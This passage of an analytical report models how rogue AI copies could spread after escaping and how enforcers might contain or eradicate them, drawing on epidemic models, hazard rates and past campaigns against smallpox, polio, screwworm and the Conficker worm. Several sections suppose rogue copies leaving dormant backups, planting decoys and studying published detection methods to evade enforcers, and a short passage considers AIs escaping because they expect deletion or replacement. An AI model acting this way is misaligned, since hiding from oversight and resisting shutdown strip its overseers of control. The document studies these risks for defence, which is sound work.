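At R = 0.8, as in the earlier example, a lineage has five copies on average over its whole history, including the original. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when there are many chances to succeed and each is small, about 45% of lineages never get beyond the original and about 1% reach 50 copies. The chance of reaching 2,000, roughly the number that could run on 10,000 H100s, METR's danger level, is practically zero.

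If R is above 1, a lineage can grow until it runs out of machines, but it can also die out while it is small. It disappears only if every copy made by the first one starts a line that disappears. With Poisson numbers, the probability q of this satisfies

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.5, q is about 0.42, so the lineage has about a 58% chance of surviving. The chance is 18% for R = 1.1 and 94% for R = 3. Repeated escapes make it more likely that at least one lineage survives. With three separate lineages at R = 1.5, the chance is 93%.

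Survival is less likely if a few copies do most of the copying. Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, simulated outbreaks of a virus that had infected people on a cruise ship. They used data from an earlier outbreak in Argentina, where each case infected 2.12 others on average but a few people infected many. Over 70% of the simulated outbreaks died out within four months without control measures. The Poisson formula would put the share that die out at about 17%.

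For uneven spread, *Trade-off between local transmission and long-range dispersal drives infectious disease outbreak size* uses a different equation,

q = (1 + R(1 − q) / k)^(−k)

where a smaller k means that fewer members do more of the spreading. Marziano and colleagues estimated a k of about 0.32. A rogue lineage that spread as unevenly as this would survive with a probability of only 17% at R = 1.5, instead of 58%.

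Rogue copies may well spread unevenly, since one that broke into a data centre could start dozens more while most of the others never found a suitable GPU. But unlike a virus, a capable AI could plan for bad luck, for example by leaving a dormant backup before it tried anything risky. Enforcers might then think the lineage had died out when it had only stopped running.

### Faster removal or fuller detection?

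If a copy makes a new one every ten days, R is proportional to how long the copy lasts, falling from 3 at 30 days to 0.5 at five days.

Enforcers will find some copies quickly and miss others, however. Suppose they find a share d of the copies after t days, and the rest last 30 days. Then

R = d × t/10 + (1 − d) × 3

| Share of copies found | R if found after 5 days | R if found after 2.5 days | R if found at once |
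|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.10 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When enforcers find only 30% of the copies, finding them twice as fast makes almost no difference, but doubling the share they find reduces R by a third. However quickly they work, they have to find more than two-thirds of the copies to get R below 1.

Epidemiologists found the same pattern with COVID-19. In almost every scenario that Grantz, Lee and colleagues modelled in *Maximizing and evaluating the impact of test-trace-isolate programs* (2021), R depended most on the share of cases that health workers detected. Faster isolation helped much less when they detected under 30% of cases. When R started at 2.5, they had to isolate at least 60% of cases to bring it below 1, even if they quarantined every contact of those cases.

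Enforcers can also do something like contact tracing, using evidence from a seized copy to find the copies it made before those multiply. During an outbreak of the Delta variant in China in 2021, health workers eventually isolated people well before they developed symptoms. R fell from a peak of 5.00 on 29 May to below 1 on 7 June, according to *Crucial control measures to contain China's first Delta variant outbreak*. But tracing has to start from a detected case, and Grantz and colleagues found that it helped most where testing was already good.

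Delay at the start also makes an outbreak harder to contain. In Marziano and colleagues' simulations, isolating just over half of the cases from the first day made it very likely that an outbreak would stay below 50 cases for four months. If isolation began 30 days after the first person's symptoms, 80% of cases had to be isolated for the same result. That delay was not much longer than one generation of infection, which was about 23 days.

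The table probably overstates the enforcers' success, because it assumes that each new copy has the same chance of detection. If copies inherit whatever hid their parent, the hidden branch of the lineage has an R of 3 however fast enforcers remove the others. An average R below 1 is therefore reassuring only if R is also below 1 for the copies that are hardest to find.

### New lineages keep arriving

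Even if every lineage dies out, there may always be rogue AI somewhere, because new lineages can keep starting. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) models an authorised population of AI systems that keeps producing unauthorised copies. If each unauthorised copy makes b new ones on average in a generation, with b below 1, each one that the authorised population produces eventually leads to an average of 1/(1 − b) unauthorised copies, including itself. This is the same sum as before, but it now has to be added up over every future copy that the authorised population produces.

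For example, suppose 1,000 lineages escape every year, R is 0.8 and each copy lasts eight days. There will be 5,000 rogue copies a year, with about 110 running at any moment. If the number of escapes triples every year along with the AI population, so does the number of rogue copies. The total would then keep growing even if enforcers could truthfully report that every known lineage was shrinking.

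R could also change if the total were larger. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a population of 16 cooperating agents would shrink but one of more than about 463 would grow. After tripling every year for two years, the 110 copies would number nearly 1,000. If they found each other and worked together as well as the agents in that example, they could pass 463 even though no single lineage came near it.

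Cadotte gives a similar case with two lineages, each of which shrinks by a quarter per generation on its own. One might supply stolen passwords and the other computing power. When both start large enough, their combined numbers grow about 64-fold in 15 generations.

Changing tactics can backfire too. Suppose one set of rules stops all copying from hijacked machines, but each copy on a rented server can still put two copies on hijacked machines. A second set does the reverse. Either set alone would wipe out the population within two generations, but if enforcers switched between them every generation, the population could double each generation. Cadotte proves such cases are possible in principle but doesn't claim they are common.

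So developers have to keep reducing the number of escapes while the enforcers remove rogue copies. In Cadotte's model, the total number of rogue copies over all time, counting each once for every generation it lasts, is finite only if the total number of arrivals is finite. It isn't enough for arrivals to become rarer. If there are 1,000 in the first year, 500 in the second, 333 in the third and so on, the yearly number falls towards zero but the total grows without limit.

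### Risk over a century and longer

The same mathematics applies to the risk of losing control for good. The *hazard rate* h is the chance of an irrecoverable failure in a given year, if none has happened before. It is much lower than the chance of an escape. Suppose that one lineage a year gets past the enforcers on average, that 58% of these survive, and that one in 100 survivors goes on to cause irrecoverable harm. The hazard is then about 0.6% a year. (The last figure is only a guess for the sake of the example, and nobody has good data for it.)

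That sounds low, but it adds up. The chance of getting through T years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

At 0.6% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 56%. A constant 1% leaves about 37%. The outlook is very different if the hazard keeps falling fast enough:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of no failure in 100 years | In 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
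| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the year) | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| 10%, 2.5%, 1.1%, 0.6%, … (10% divided by the year squared) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving every year) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The enforcers have a chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite number and none of them is 100%. In the last row they add up to 20%. In the second row the hazard also falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the enforcers are certain to fail eventually.

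If the hazard falls quickly, most of the danger comes early. In the last row, more than half of the total risk comes in the first year, when the enforcers have the least experience. If the hazard started at 10% but took a decade to halve each time, the chance of lasting for ever would be about 22%. If it started at 1% and declined just as slowly, the chance would be about 86%.

The other is that any permanent minimum hazard, however small, eventually leads to failure. But a constant hazard of 0.01% a year gives even odds of lasting about 6,900 years, and few people would call such a defence a failure. Asking whether a defence would last for ever is useful for seeing where it is heading, but a century is a more sensible period for judging it.

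### What could make the hazard fall?

The yearly hazard is roughly the number of lineages times the chance that each causes an irrecoverable failure. If the number of lineages triples every year, halving the hazard each year requires cutting the chance per lineage to a sixth of the previous year's level. Enforcers probably could not keep that up for long. A lasting fall in the hazard therefore depends on limiting new escapes, and probably on slowing the growth in systems capable of escaping.

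Some defences, such as patched software and cleaner indoor air, keep working without anyone having to defeat new attackers each year. An enforcer's advantage in skill is less durable, because rogue systems improve too.

The risk of being caught could also reduce the number of attempts. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith points out that an AI's decision to go rogue depends on whether power would be useful to it, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be and how good the alternative is. If enforcement makes success unlikely, an AI that is reasonably content with its situation has less reason to try, so enforcers would lower n as well as p.

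This deterrence doesn't work on every system. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI that expects its developer to delete it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about models that expect a replacement within months. Others may overestimate their chances. But these attempts would mostly come from systems too weak to win, so they might give the defenders practice before stronger systems try.

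### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The pessimistic view is that the hazard won't fall by itself, and may rise as technology improves. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

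The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

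One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Civilisation could fall without any one person destroying it, because among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. In another example, five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a pathogen that kills billions. Making the pathogen is harder, but one success is enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

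Both examples follow the logic of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with n counting people instead of lineages. Rogue AI could make things worse by adding potential attackers and by helping unskilled people carry out attacks.

Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, because a vulnerability can close, for example when someone invents an affordable protection. Where no protection is possible, the world would need much better preventive policing and global governance. AI enforcers would be one form of such policing, so the hypothesis is partly an argument for having them. But it also implies that they would have to be far more reliable than any police force has ever been.

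### Carlsmith's global vulnerability

Carlsmith describes a weakness specific to AI, the *global vulnerability condition*, in which people stay in control only because they restrict what powerful AI systems can do, because those systems choose not to seek power, or both. If both safeguards fail, there is a real chance that people lose control permanently. A vulnerability is *local* if failure would do less harm, as when an AI could spoil its own training but couldn't escape.

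Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid a situation where a single superintelligent AI could easily take over the world. But this optimism depends on other powerful AI systems holding that AI in check, and relying on them creates a broader vulnerability. They might join forces with the AI they were supposed to restrain, or each might separately stop working for people. So a large population of enforcers would make people less vulnerable to any one rogue but more dependent on how the enforcers behave.

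Carlsmith suggests several ways out. AI that doesn't plan, or that has no goals beyond its immediate task, could do some of the work, such as checking code for hidden weaknesses. Ordinary software and people could do some too. Where defence is much easier than attack, weaker systems might hold back stronger ones. Carlsmith still expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to a global vulnerability condition of some kind, but how hard it would be to avoid disaster under that condition is a separate question.

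Byrnes (2022) is more pessimistic, arguing in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AI systems that can do any intellectual work people can) would often fail to stop bad ones. The reasons include the advantage of attack over defence, limited resources and people's reluctance to trust even a good AGI with enough power. Byrnes doubts that better computer security or global coordination would be enough, and thinks the remaining options may all be extreme. One is to use force to stop anyone from building AGI. Another is to rely on friendly AGIs that don't accept correction, though accepting correction is part of what makes an enforcer aligned in the sense used here.

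### Learning from partial failures

Most failures leave people able to respond, which is a reason for more optimism. For example, the monitoring changes that Hugging Face and OpenAI made after the July 2026 attack should also help against other agents.

A simple model shows how much this kind of learning could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 escapes a year at first, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an irrecoverable failure. Without any learning, the chance of getting through one year without such a failure would be about 37%. Suppose instead that each escape leads to repairs that make further escapes 10% less frequent. There would then be about 88 escapes in the first century and about 22 in the next 900 years. The chance of no irrecoverable failure would be about 92% after a century and 90% after 1,000 years.

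The result depends on how much people learn from each escape. If each escape made later ones only 1% less frequent, there would be nearly 700 escapes in the first century, and the chance of getting through that century would be about 50%.

Defenders who learn only from failures also face a limit, because they have fewer chances to learn as escapes become rarer. The hazard ends up falling in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, which is too slow for the total hazard over all years to be finite. Defenders can avoid this limit by learning from tests and near misses, which they can arrange as often as they like.

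The model leaves out two important problems. Enforcers can't learn from an escape that nobody notices. Rogue systems can also learn, especially if the enforcers' methods become public, so a repair that once worked may stop working.

A long period without disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose people think the annual hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After 20 years without an irrecoverable failure, they should be about 89% confident in the lower figure, assuming the hazard has stayed the same. But 20 years without such a failure while AI systems were weak would be little evidence about the first year with much stronger ones.

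The two sides disagree mainly about whether the contest will be repeated. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that it won't be, because once many groups have AGI, whoever attacks first probably wins. The attacker would hide while its AI rapidly improved its own intelligence and weapons. Nobody would then get a second chance, and lessons from earlier failures would help only if they prevented this particular attack.

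The evidence so far fits the optimistic view better, because every known failure has been recoverable. But any report would have to find this, since people who had permanently lost control could not write one. The break-ins and copying tests of 2026 suggest that, if AI improves gradually, there will be many small failures to learn from before a very large one. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, or if an attack did irreversible harm at the first attempt.

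### A hidden rogue and the pressure to keep building

One undiscovered copy could also affect decisions about AI for decades. If people shut down a rogue lineage but can't be sure they found every copy, they may feel obliged to keep building stronger AI in case a survivor is secretly improving and could catch up. But each new generation of AI could itself escape or be misaligned. If each carried a 1% risk of irrecoverable failure and a new one appeared every year, the chance of getting through a century would again be 37%, even if the hidden copy never became active.

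Stronger models could also make smaller rogue populations dangerous. In Crawley and Tanaka's theory, more capable agents have a lower critical population size, so a number of rogue copies that was too small to grow last year might be large enough this year. They recommend that developers re-estimate the threshold for each generation of models.

How much pressure a hidden copy creates depends on how fast it could improve with very little computing power. A copy that stays on a few machines to avoid notice can't run many experiments, and if it takes more machines, it is easier to find. Most of its progress would probably come from downloading others' open models. In that case, if developers kept publishing their models, the defenders' racing ahead would partly help the hidden copy improve, and a general slowdown would slow it too.

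A completely dormant copy falls behind as the flaws it could exploit get patched, its passwords expire and its model becomes outdated, although it could download a newer model after restarting. The defenders would need to keep searching and patching, but they wouldn't necessarily need a stronger model every year.

If a few hundred GPUs are enough for an AI to improve itself quickly, this reassurance fails. The defenders would then have to find every copy or stay ahead indefinitely, and staying ahead could require AI systems that people no longer understood well enough to control. Nobody knows how much computing power such self-improvement would take, yet whether it is safe to slow down after an escape depends heavily on it.

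## What do campaigns to eradicate diseases, pests and worms teach?

Health officials and wildlife managers have tried for more than a century to eradicate unwanted populations, and they have worked out in some detail when this is possible. Their criteria can help people decide whether to try to remove every copy of a rogue AI or only keep the number small.

### When eradication is feasible

Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, define eradication as the complete and permanent removal of a wild population from an area by a fixed date. If a campaign has no end date, they count it as continuing control, whatever its organisers call it. Eradication can succeed only if

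- the campaign removes animals faster than they reproduce, however few are left
- no new animals get in
- every animal that can breed is at risk.

Three more criteria determine whether eradication is better than continued control. People must be able to detect the animals when few are left, the benefits must justify the cost, and the campaign must have legal and public support.

The first criterion is hard to meet because the last animals take the longest to find. Hunters needed 12 years to remove the feral goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers only about 29 square kilometres. The survivors of each year's hunt learned to avoid people and dogs. They also had more to eat, so their birth rate doubled. The last five goats cost $10,000 each to remove, and the last one took 1,000 days of hunters' time.

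Stopping early would have wasted most of this work. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist John Parkes, who warned managers that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure". Feral goats can increase by 75% a year, so a herd cut to 1% of its original size could recover in about eight years. A rogue AI lineage that doubled every month would recover from the same cut in less than seven months.

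*The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) gives three similar indicators that a disease can be eradicated. Health workers need an effective way to stop transmission and a practical test for infections that could spread. The disease should also depend on humans to survive, with no animals or other places from which it could return.

Dowdle separates several goals that people often confuse. *Control* reduces a disease to an acceptable level. *Elimination* reduces it to zero in one area, where defences must continue. *Eradication* reduces infections to zero worldwide, so defences can stop. *Extinction* means the disease agent no longer exists even in laboratories, and Dowdle had no example of it.

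### Smallpox

Smallpox met these criteria unusually well. It infected only people, nearly every case had a recognisable rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protected people for years. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In crowded places, that still left enough unprotected people for the virus to keep spreading. In late 1966, health workers in eastern Nigeria were short of vaccine, so they instead looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This method, called *ring vaccination*, worked partly because the vaccine could protect people even a few days after they were exposed, which gave a quick team time to get ahead of an outbreak.

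Ring vaccination needs far less vaccine, but it depends on finding the cases. In India, search teams went from house to house, eventually visiting more than 100 million homes. Officials paid rewards for reports of new cases and raised the rewards as smallpox became rarer. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967.

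Enforcers could use this method too. After finding a rogue copy, they could immediately patch the machines it could reach and cancel the passwords it had seen, without first protecting every machine. But a rogue copy has no obvious symptom, like a rash, that would make it easy to find, and it can infect a new machine in an hour.

Smallpox no longer spreads, but the virus still exists. In 1978 it infected a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and she died. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom near Washington, and some still contained live virus. Its genetic sequence is public, so a skilled laboratory might be able to rebuild it. An eradicated disease can therefore return from a laboratory, and most people alive today have never had the smallpox vaccine.

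### Polio's last cases

In 1988, when polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, WHO and its partners set out to eradicate it by 2000. They recorded only six cases of wild polio in 2021, but there were 99 in 2024, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The campaign has cost more than $20 billion and has recently spent around $1 billion a year. In a year with six cases, that is more than $150 million per case. This figure makes the campaign look a little less efficient than it is, because most of the money protects children in places where the virus would otherwise come back. For the same reason, spending can't fall along with the number of cases.

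Polio is much harder to detect than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time doctors see a patient, the virus may have passed through a few hundred people. Health workers therefore also test sewage for the virus. Reaching every child is difficult too. Militants have killed many vaccinators in Pakistan, and the CIA damaged trust in vaccination there by using a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign to search for Osama bin Laden. Similarly, if enforcers policing rogue AI used software updates as cover for other kinds of surveillance, more people would probably refuse the updates.

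The oral polio vaccine caused another problem. It contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from a vaccinated child to others. This can help by immunising some children whom health workers missed. But where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can keep spreading and mutating until it causes paralysis again.

In 2016 countries stopped using the part of the polio vaccine that protected against type 2, because the wild type 2 virus had disappeared. But viruses descended from the vaccine were still circulating, and fewer children were then immune to them. In 2020 vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more than 1,000 people, while wild polio paralysed 140. A counter-worm that copies itself carries a similar risk that its descendants will cause harm.

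### Malaria and fading support

WHO's malaria campaign of 1955 to 1969 relied mainly on the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes often rest on a wall after biting someone, so workers sprayed the insides of houses. If they kept this up for several years, the parasite would die out in people and the spraying could stop. The campaign, which left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, helped free many countries from malaria, especially in Europe and the Americas.

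Elsewhere, mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and the parasites became resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. The campaign also relied heavily on American funding, which fell after 1963. The planners had promised a short, expensive effort, and governments were reluctant to pay for a long one.

Sri Lanka came very close to eliminating malaria, going from nearly three million recorded cases in 1946 to fewer than 20 in 1963. It then cut back its spraying, and by 1969 there were more than 500,000 cases in a year. Any defence is vulnerable in this way if its success removes the visible reason to fund it. Dowdle adds that a failed campaign also damages its organisers' credibility and health workers' confidence, but credits malaria and other failed campaigns with teaching people much of what they know about eradication. Sri Lanka finally got rid of malaria in the 2010s.

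### How sterile flies defeated the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and occasionally of people. An infestation can kill a cow within ten days. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), noticed that a female mates only once, so she has no offspring if her mate is sterile. Knipling and his colleague Raymond Bushland therefore bred flies in huge numbers, sterilised them with radiation and released them.

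Knipling's reasoning fits in one equation. Suppose there are N wild males and an equal number of wild females, and the population would normally grow by a factor λ (lambda) in each generation. If people release S sterile males that compete equally for mates, a female's chance of finding a fertile one is N / (N + S). The next generation is then

N(next) = λN × N / (N + S)

The population shrinks if S is more than (λ − 1) × N. With λ = 5 and a million wild males, the threshold is four million sterile males per generation. The table shows what happens above and below it.

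| Generation | Wild males, with 9 million sterile males released each time | Wild males, with 3 million released each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |
| 5 | 0 | even more |

Releasing nine million sterile male flies at a time works better with each release, because they increasingly outnumber the remaining wild males. Releasing three million at a time only delays the wild population's growth, so a third of the flies achieves much less than a third of the result. Hunting goats, by contrast, becomes less effective with each hunt.

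Enforcers could get a similar effect with decoys. If rogue copies look for each other to trade stolen passwords, a fixed number of fake partners will make up a growing share of those they find as real copies become rare. Decoys would do nothing against a copy that works alone, and copies that know each other's digital signatures could ignore the fakes.

Early trials also confirmed how much re-entry matters. On Sanibel Island, 3 kilometres from the Florida mainland, up to 80% of the egg masses that researchers collected failed to hatch, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. But females that had already mated kept flying in from the mainland. In 1954, researchers tried Curaçao, 65 kilometres from Venezuela, and cleared the island within four months.

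The USDA next cleared screwworms from the southeastern United States, finishing by 1959. According to NC State University, this took 18 months, nearly 500 people and 20 aircraft. USDA APHIS's *New World Screwworm Ready Reference Guide* puts the cost at $10 million, compared with earlier losses to farmers there of up to $20 million a year. The campaign in the Southwest cost another $32 million and ended in 1966.

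Screwworm flies could still come in from Mexico, so the United States kept releasing sterile ones along the border. The Georgia Mosquito Control Association describes a barrier about 2,000 miles long and 300 to 500 miles wide, which needed 125 million sterile males a week. After heavy rain in 1971 and a mild winter, recorded cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972. In 1976 the fly infested about 1.5 million cattle in Texas alone.

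The remedy was to push the barrier south to where it could be shorter. The United States and Mexico signed an agreement in 1972, and the campaign moved through Mexico and Central America until Panama was free of the fly in 2006. Colombia One's *The US War on Flesh-Eating Worms in Latin America* puts the total cost at about $955 million in the United States and Mexico and $341 million in Central America.

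In 2020 the barrier in Panama needed 14.7 million sterile flies a week and cost $15 million a year, according to a magazine article quoted in Animal Health Digest's *Never seen a screwworm*. By the USDA's estimate for 1996, being free of the fly was worth $796 million a year to American farmers. On these figures, farmers gained more in under two years than the whole campaign had cost, although the estimates come from different periods and don't adjust for inflation.

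The companies that rent out powerful GPUs are a similarly narrow place to defend against rogue AI. But a rogue copy may get round the large providers more easily than flies can get round Panama, by finding a small provider that doesn't check its customers.

### The screwworm's return

The screwworm fly reached the Florida Keys in 2016 and killed at least 135 of about 1,000 endangered Key deer. It infested 13 islands, with one more case on the mainland. Skoda and colleagues report that officials released about 188 million sterile flies from 35 sites before they declared the outbreak over. A well-equipped programme could therefore eliminate the fly again while the new outbreak was small.

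In 2023, however, the screwworm got past the barrier in Panama. The American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm* (2025) lists several likely causes, including interruptions to fly production during the COVID-19 pandemic, illegal cattle imports and the difficulty of searching the dense forest on the border with Colombia. The fly then spread north through Central America and Mexico, and the United States confirmed its first cases in June 2026.

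At first the American outbreak seemed to be fading. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* (2026) reports 30 cases in June, 14 in July and four in August, a decline that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins presented as a success for the government's response. The entomologist Dave Taylor had warned in July that cases could still rise sharply, especially if ranchers didn't report them or the fly was spreading unnoticed among wild animals.

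By 6 November there were 116 confirmed screwworm cases, up nearly 55% in about a week (Gibbs, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, 2026). Ten days later there were 139 in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (The Gilmer Mirror, *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states*, 2026). The outbreak was still spreading on 29 November (Davies, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies*, 2026). The United States is again trying to remove a pest that it had got rid of 60 years earlier.

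The main obstacle is the supply of sterile flies. Rollins said the campaign needed 400 to 500 million a week, while the only plant then operating made 100 million. KSL reports that the United States released 500 million a week in the 1960s and 1970s, but the old factories closed after the danger passed. Taylor blamed this on overconfidence. A converted plant in Mexico opened in June 2026 and is planned to make 60 to 100 million a week. Together, the two plants would make at most half of what Rollins said was needed.

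The incumbents have an advantage because computing power is easier to redirect than fly production. A company that stopped using a data centre to search for rogue AI could start again the same day. But a quiet decade could still weaken the incumbents, even if they had more chips than ever, as staff leave, agreements between providers lapse, and emergency procedures go untested.

### Rats on islands

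The first recorded eradication of rats was in 1951 on Rouzic, a French island of 3.3 hectares, according to *Eradication of Invasive Predators on Seabird Islands*. Sixty years later, a British charity, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, tried to eradicate rats from an area about 30,000 times as large.

Rats reached South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic, on the ships of seal hunters and whalers, and ate the eggs and chicks of ground-nesting birds. Between 2011 and 2015 a charity used helicopters to spread poisoned bait over about 1,000 square kilometres. The whole project cost around £10 million. The team could work on one part of the island at a time because the rats couldn't cross the glaciers that separated the parts. People with dogs later searched for survivors and found none, and in 2018 the charity declared the island free of rodents.

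Poisoned bait avoids some of the trouble with the goats on Raoul Island. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, says a single aerial baiting can remove rodents, while removing hoofed animals usually takes a series of hunts with changing methods. If every rat eats the bait within a few days, none of them has time to learn or breed. Enforcers could apply the same approach to a rogue AI by closing all its known accounts at once. Isolating data centres from each other would serve the same purpose as the glaciers, by preventing copies from returning to a data centre after enforcers have cleaned it.

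The long wait before the announcement was also important. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some rats have survived and that each survey would find signs of them 60% of the time. After three surveys that find nothing, the chance of survivors is

(0.5 × 0.4³) / (0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5) = 6%

Dormant AI copies would invalidate this calculation. Suppose there is a 25% chance that active copies survived, a 25% chance that only a stored backup did, and a 50% chance that nothing did. If three equally good searches of running machines found nothing, there would still be a 35% chance that something had survived. More searches could not bring this below 33%, because they would never find the backup.

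### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, is a closer comparison. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited in October 2008, a month before the worm appeared. By early 2009 Conficker had still infected several million computers, and some estimates were above ten million. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, routes the patch didn't close. The worm also turned off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites.

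Each day the Conficker worm used the date to generate 250 internet domain names where infected machines could look for instructions. Its creators needed to register only one of them to reach the machines. Researchers worked out the formula and could predict the names. In February 2009 Microsoft, other companies and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names before the worm's creators could use them.

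Within weeks, the worm's authors released a new version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 domain endings, including national ones. Registering them all at $10 each would have cost over $180 million a year, so the group had to persuade registries around the world to block the names for free. Each infected machine tried only 500 of these names a day, so if the group missed one, the authors could have used it to reach about 1% of the machines that day.

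The blocking mostly worked, although the new version could also receive files directly from other infected machines. In April 2009 its creators used these direct connections to install programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software. They did little with the worm after that, and the huge attack many people had feared never happened.

Removing the worm went much less well. Six years after the group took over the domains, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Owners seemed to be removing the worm more slowly than they were replacing old versions of Windows. Police later made another piece of malware, Emotet, delete itself, but the group couldn't do this with Conficker because it accepted only files that carried its authors' digital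 signature.

The working group contained Conficker but did not come close to eradicating it. Containment was good enough for most purposes because the worm had lost contact with its creators. A rogue AI cut off in the same way would be more dangerous, because each surviving copy could decide what to do without waiting for instructions.

### How rogue AI measures up

The answers depend a good deal on the hardware a lineage uses. The table compares copies of a large model that needs data-centre GPUs with copies of a small model that can run on household devices, like those in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

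| Criterion | Large model in data centres | Small model on household devices |
|---|---|---|
| Removal is faster than growth, however few copies remain | Possible if nearly all providers cooperate | Doubtful, because many owners never clean or update their devices |
| No re-entry | Possible for one lineage, but new ones can keep escaping | The same, with more ways to return |
| Every copy that can reproduce is at risk | Most running copies are, but hidden backups aren't | Many copies are out of reach |
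| People can detect the last copies | Perhaps, from bills and power use, but not dormant copies | Unlikely |
| There is an effective way to stop spread | Yes, by closing accounts and fixing flaws | Only on devices that still receive updates |
| There is no other source from which it could return | No, because weights can be stored anywhere | No, for the same reason |
| The benefits justify the cost | Probably, if the lineage is small and dangerous | Only if the copies can do serious harm |
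| The law and the public support removal | Likely in countries that agree to cooperate | Harder, because enforcers need access to people's homes or devices |

People might eradicate one lineage of rogue AI, as Britain eradicated the muskrat, but eradicating rogue AI in general would also require stopping every future escape. Bomford and O'Brien think feral cats are probably impossible to eradicate where people keep cats as pets, because some pets will always run away. The same applies to rogue AI as long as people run millions of useful AI agents and publish models that anyone can download. California's campaigns against insects had 27 successes by the mid-1980s, but 15 of them were against the same fruit fly.

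How far a pest travels can also matter more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but spread slowly, but failed to eradicate mink, which breed more slowly and travel further. A rogue AI that replicates quickly inside one data centre may therefore be easier to remove than one that replicates slowly but has a few copies in each of 50 countries.

### Where the comparison breaks down

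A rogue AI can hide more easily than the screwworm because its weights can stay in storage indefinitely, whereas a screwworm fly soon dies if it can't find an animal. At typical cloud prices, storing the weights of a model the size of GLM-4.7 costs less than $10 a month. But a person, another copy of the AI or a scheduled program has to load the weights onto suitable hardware before they can run, which gives enforcers another chance to notice them.

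A rogue AI could also hide on purpose. The surviving goats on Raoul Island learned only from being hunted, but an AI could study published detection methods, test itself against them and leave a few obvious copies as decoys. The number of detected copies might then fall only because the enforcers were removing the decoys.

A rogue AI could also redesign itself. Resistance to DDT took years to spread through mosquito populations because it depended on which mosquitoes survived and bred. Conficker's human authors replaced their list of domains within weeks, and a capable AI might do the same within hours. Very small animal populations sometimes die out because the survivors can't find mates, but a single AI copy can restart a lineage by itself.

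Defenders can patch software much faster than vaccinators could protect people. Vaccinators had to reach hundreds of millions of people by hand, while over 100 million unprotected babies were born every year. Patches could remove some flaws from most computers before a slow-growing rogue AI lineage had doubled once. But new devices often leave the factory with old software, and Conficker showed that machines that miss a patch can stay infected for a long time.

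### Containment or eradication?

Eradication means one large bill, and containment means a smaller one every year. Bomford and O'Brien compare them by discounting, which counts future money as worth less than money today. If containment costs c a year and the discount rate is r, paying for it for ever is worth c / r today. Eradication costs E and succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, people must pay for containment anyway. On cost alone, it is worth trying if

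E < p × c / r

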